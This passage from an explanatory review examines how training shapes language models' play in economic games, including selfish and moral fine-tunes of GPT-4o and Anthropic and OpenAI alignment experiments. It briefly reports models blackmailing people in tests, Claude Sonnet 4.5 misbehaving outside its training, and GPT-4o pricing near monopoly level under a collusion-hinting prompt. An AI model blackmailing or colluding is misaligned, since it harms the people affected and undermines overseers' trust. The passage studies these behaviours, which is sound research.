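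On multiple-choice questions that resembled the documents, the versions ranked as expected. In more realistic conversations, the first two usually behaved about equally well, and at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, the average scores of all three were too close to tell apart. On one test of concern for people's well-being, the version trained on stories of bad AIs did better than the one trained on stories of good AIs.

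The studies tested different training, so they don't directly contradict each other. Anthropic's documents described Claude's own character, and its later reinforcement learning targeted harmful behaviour. OpenAI's documents described fictional AIs, and its later reinforcement learning consisted of tasks such as mathematics and programming.

The OpenAI experiment exposes a weakness in the Anthropic one. In the OpenAI experiment, documents with opposite messages had similar effects in conversation, perhaps because both drew attention to the subject. In the Anthropic experiment, Kutasov and colleagues compared models trained on their documents with models not trained on them, but not with models trained on documents with the opposite message, so some of the improvement could have come from the subject rather than the values described. They also found that models that recalled the constitution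 better blackmailed less, which suggests that the content mattered too.

Lindsey writes that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Kutasov and colleagues saw an example in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained directly on artificial dilemmas. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from that training it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models. Those three later models also cooperated more than Sonnet 4.5 in the last round of Affonso's games. That may be a coincidence, but it would make sense if the newer training generalized better.

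### When can an open-weight model stand in for a closed one?

Shapira and colleagues compared only open-weight models, but they suggest that their results may extend to closed ones because the pattern was consistent from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. They leave open whether it holds in the very largest models.

A result from an open-weight model applies to a closed model only if the two were tuned similarly in the ways that affect that result. Results differ even among open-weight families. Base models predicted people better than tuned ones in 17 of 17 comparisons within the Llama family, but in only 8 of 12 within DeepSeek's. The rules of the game can also affect the result. The base models' large overall advantage in bargaining shrank to 10 wins against 7 when one player's share lost 20% of its value each round.

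The effect of identical tuning depends on how the base model already behaves. Under the reward formula for preference training, a scaled advantage of 1 for cooperating multiplies the odds of cooperating by about 2.7. A base model that cooperates half the time would rise to 73%, a gain of 23 points. The gain would be 13 points for a model that starts at 10%, and only 6 for one that starts at 90%. Results from open-weight models are therefore a better guide to the direction of an effect than to its size, though even the direction would change if a company rewarded the opposite behaviour.

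Later training can also weaken an effect. The documents in the OpenAI experiment came from an earlier study by Tice and colleagues, which had not tested frontier models. In that study, models trained on the good examples chose the better answer about 75% of the time, and those trained on the bad examples did so about 60% of the time. On the same questions, OpenAI found a smaller gap than a researcher would have expected from the earlier study alone, and the effect of the bad examples tended to disappear after reasoning training.

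In rock-paper-scissors, OpenAI's closed GPT-5.1 played more like Google's Gemini models than like OpenAI's open-weight model, so an open-weight model from the same company may not be the safest stand-in for a closed one.

Researchers can strengthen the case for using an open model as a stand-in by checking whether the closed model shows the same side effects. For example, tuning seems to have given Llama 3.1 a bias towards inaction, and the three closed models that Cheung and colleagues tested show the same bias, which makes a common cause more likely. This check can also fail. Huang found opposite biases in two newer closed models. Tuning might still have caused both, but a single explanation based on Llama would not predict them.

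### Training GPT-4o to be selfish or moral

Some companies let customers fine-tune closed models, so outsiders can run experiments on them. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to make two versions, one meant to be selfish and the other moral.

The researchers first compared the ordinary GPT-4o with 112 people from an earlier experiment in three games: a sequential prisoner's dilemma, in which the second player sees the first player's choice before choosing, and trust and ultimatum games simplified to two options for each player. GPT-4o cooperated far more than people did, and its choices barely changed with the stakes. Across six versions of the dilemma, the share of people who cooperated as first player ranged from 18% to 43%, while GPT-4o's rate stayed between 94% and 100%. It also predicted that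 only about half of other players would do the same.

Even when Lu and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was purely self-interested, it still cooperated at a high rate. OpenAI's reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini, with no special training, almost never cooperated except when accepting ultimatum offers.

The researchers then wrote 400 training examples for each version, all from the sequential prisoner's dilemma. Each example gave a new set of payoffs, a calculation and the best strategy. The selfish version was to maximise its own expected payoff. The moral version was to maximise

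½ × own expected payoff + ½ × own payoff if the other player used the same strategy

The second half represents an idea from Immanuel Kant's ethics, that people should act as they would want everyone to act.

One example shows how the two differ. Both players get 81 if they cooperate and 38 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 90 and the other gets 34. A selfish second player never cooperates, because 90 is more than 81. A selfish first player, perhaps surprisingly, does. In the human data, 28% of second players repay cooperation and 11% cooperate after a defection, according to the players' own estimates, which the researchers used as the model's beliefs. Cooperating first is then worth

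0.28 × 81 + 0.72 × 34 ≈ 47.2

and defecting first is worth

0.11 × 90 + 0.89 × 38 ≈ 43.7

Repaying cooperation lowers the moral version's payoff by about 1.5 points on average, given how rarely the other player is expected to cooperate first. But if both players followed the same strategy, repaying would raise the average payoff from 62 to 81, so the moral version should repay.

The table shows what the models did after training.

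| Share of choices | People | GPT-4o | Selfish version | Moral version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dilemma: cooperates as first player | 30% | 97% | 100% | 98% |
| Dilemma: repays cooperation | 31% | 98% | 0% | 89% |
| Dilemma: cooperates after a defection | 6% | 2% | 0% | 6% |
| Trust game: invests | 44% | 97% | 100% | 99% |
| Trust game: returns money | 33% | 95% | 55% | 88% |
| Ultimatum game: offers an even split | 51% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
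| Ultimatum game: accepts an uneven split | 91% | 92% | 56% | 49% |

The biggest change is in the second row, where only 400 examples took the selfish version from repaying cooperation almost every time to never repaying it. That change is larger than the gap between Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Nano in Affonso's games.

Lu and colleagues conclude that the selfish version maximises its payoff in most situations, but their data from the other two games don't support this well. A selfish second player in the trust game returns nothing, yet this version returned money 55% of the time, and more often when keeping it was worth 90 points than when it was worth 80. Selfish training also made the model less selfish when it was offered 15 points in the ultimatum game. The selfish version always rejected the offer, even though rejecting it earned only 10, while the ordinary GPT-4o accepted it 54% of the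 time.

The selfish version did not play fully strategically as first player in the dilemma either. It always cooperated, even when its stated beliefs made defecting more profitable. The researchers suggest that this was a habit learned from their training examples, many of which they had chosen because cooperating first was the best move.

Fine-tuning nevertheless had some effects far outside the training game. In a task where two sellers repeatedly set prices and the prompt implicitly encouraged collusion, ordinary GPT-4o charged close to the monopoly price. The selfish version charged less, and the moral version less still. Fine-tuning also made GPT-4o much better at resisting attempts to trick it into harmful answers, although the training examples didn't mention this.

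The experiment therefore shows that late training can change a closed model's strategic behaviour quickly and broadly, but not always in the intended direction. It also shows how a company might accidentally change its model's play by training it on something else. The experiment was not meant to make GPT-4o more human overall, and it did not. Both versions moved closer to people in repaying cooperation and returning money, but further away in accepting uneven offers.

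### Training on human choices

Other researchers train models to match people directly. Binz and colleagues (2025) trained the open-weight model Centaur on psychology experiments, and Kolluri and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models to predict people's behaviour in social science experiments. Both projects try to reduce the difference between models and people through training, which doesn't require knowing what caused it.

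Models can also come to behave more like humans in some respects without being trained on human choices. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* compared eight language models with ten decision models, a new class of model that gives a probability for each option on a list instead of writing an answer. Developers tune decision models for tasks such as ranking customer requests. The researchers propose training on human choices only as a next step.

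They tested the models on a survey about household spending, five economic games and a field experiment in which job applicants chose between working arrangements. In all three, the four strongest decision models matched the distribution of human answers more closely than the language models did. In the games, the difference was significant in 79 of 80 comparisons.

The job experiment shows the difference most clearly. As the pay gap between two jobs changed, the share of people who chose the more flexible job changed gradually. The strongest decision models reproduced this pattern. Language models tended to switch abruptly, choosing one job almost every time below a certain pay gap and the other almost every time above it.

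The language models still scored higher on the games' behavioural Turing test, because they gave the most common human answer more often. A wide spread of answers is also easier to achieve than it might seem. Human choices in some games vary so much that a uniform guess is hard to beat, and only the strongest decision models were significantly closer to people than that.

Part of the difference may come from how the researchers collected the answers. The decision models output probabilities directly, while the language models each gave 50 separate answers per game. Reading probabilities from the language models too, as Shapira and colleagues did, would have made the comparison closer. Until someone does this, the result can't show how much of the decision models' advantage comes from their training.

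### Does training a gap away reveal its cause?

Fine-tuning on human choices could correct a difference from human play whether the difference came from pretraining or from alignment tuning. So if this fine-tuning makes a model play like a person, the result doesn't show that alignment tuning caused the difference.

Suppose tuning and pretraining seem equally likely to have caused a gap. Suppose also that fine-tuning would close the gap 95% of the time if tuning had caused it, and 90% of the time if pretraining had. A success then raises the probability that tuning was the cause from 50% to only

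0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90) ≈ 51%

These numbers are invented, but the problem is general. An experiment can distinguish two causes only if they predict different results, and both causes here predict that enough fine-tuning will work. The GPT-4o experiment has the same limitation because it started from a model that OpenAI had already tuned. It shows what further training can do to that model, but not how the model came to cooperate so much.

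A failure of fine-tuning would be more informative if one cause made it much more likely than the other did. For instance, a habit that persisted after fine-tuning might have been firmly established in pretraining. But fine-tuning can also fail because the examples were too few or badly chosen, as they may have been for the selfish version's ultimatum play.

Researchers can identify a cause by training one base model in two ways and testing all three versions. Cheung and colleagues came close to this by comparing Llama 3.1, its chatbot version and Centaur, but outsiders can't do the same for Claude, GPT or Gemini.

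Anthropic could test how training on documents about its constitution affects cooperation, and it may already have suitable models. In one experiment, Kutasov and colleagues prepared four versions of a model in the same class as Claude Haiku. The first had only general training. The second learned from documents about the constitution before the same general training, and the other two combined those documents with different examples of good answers. All four then went through reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm. If the first two versions played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma against the same opponents, the difference in how often they cooperated would show how much the documents affect cooperation in that model.
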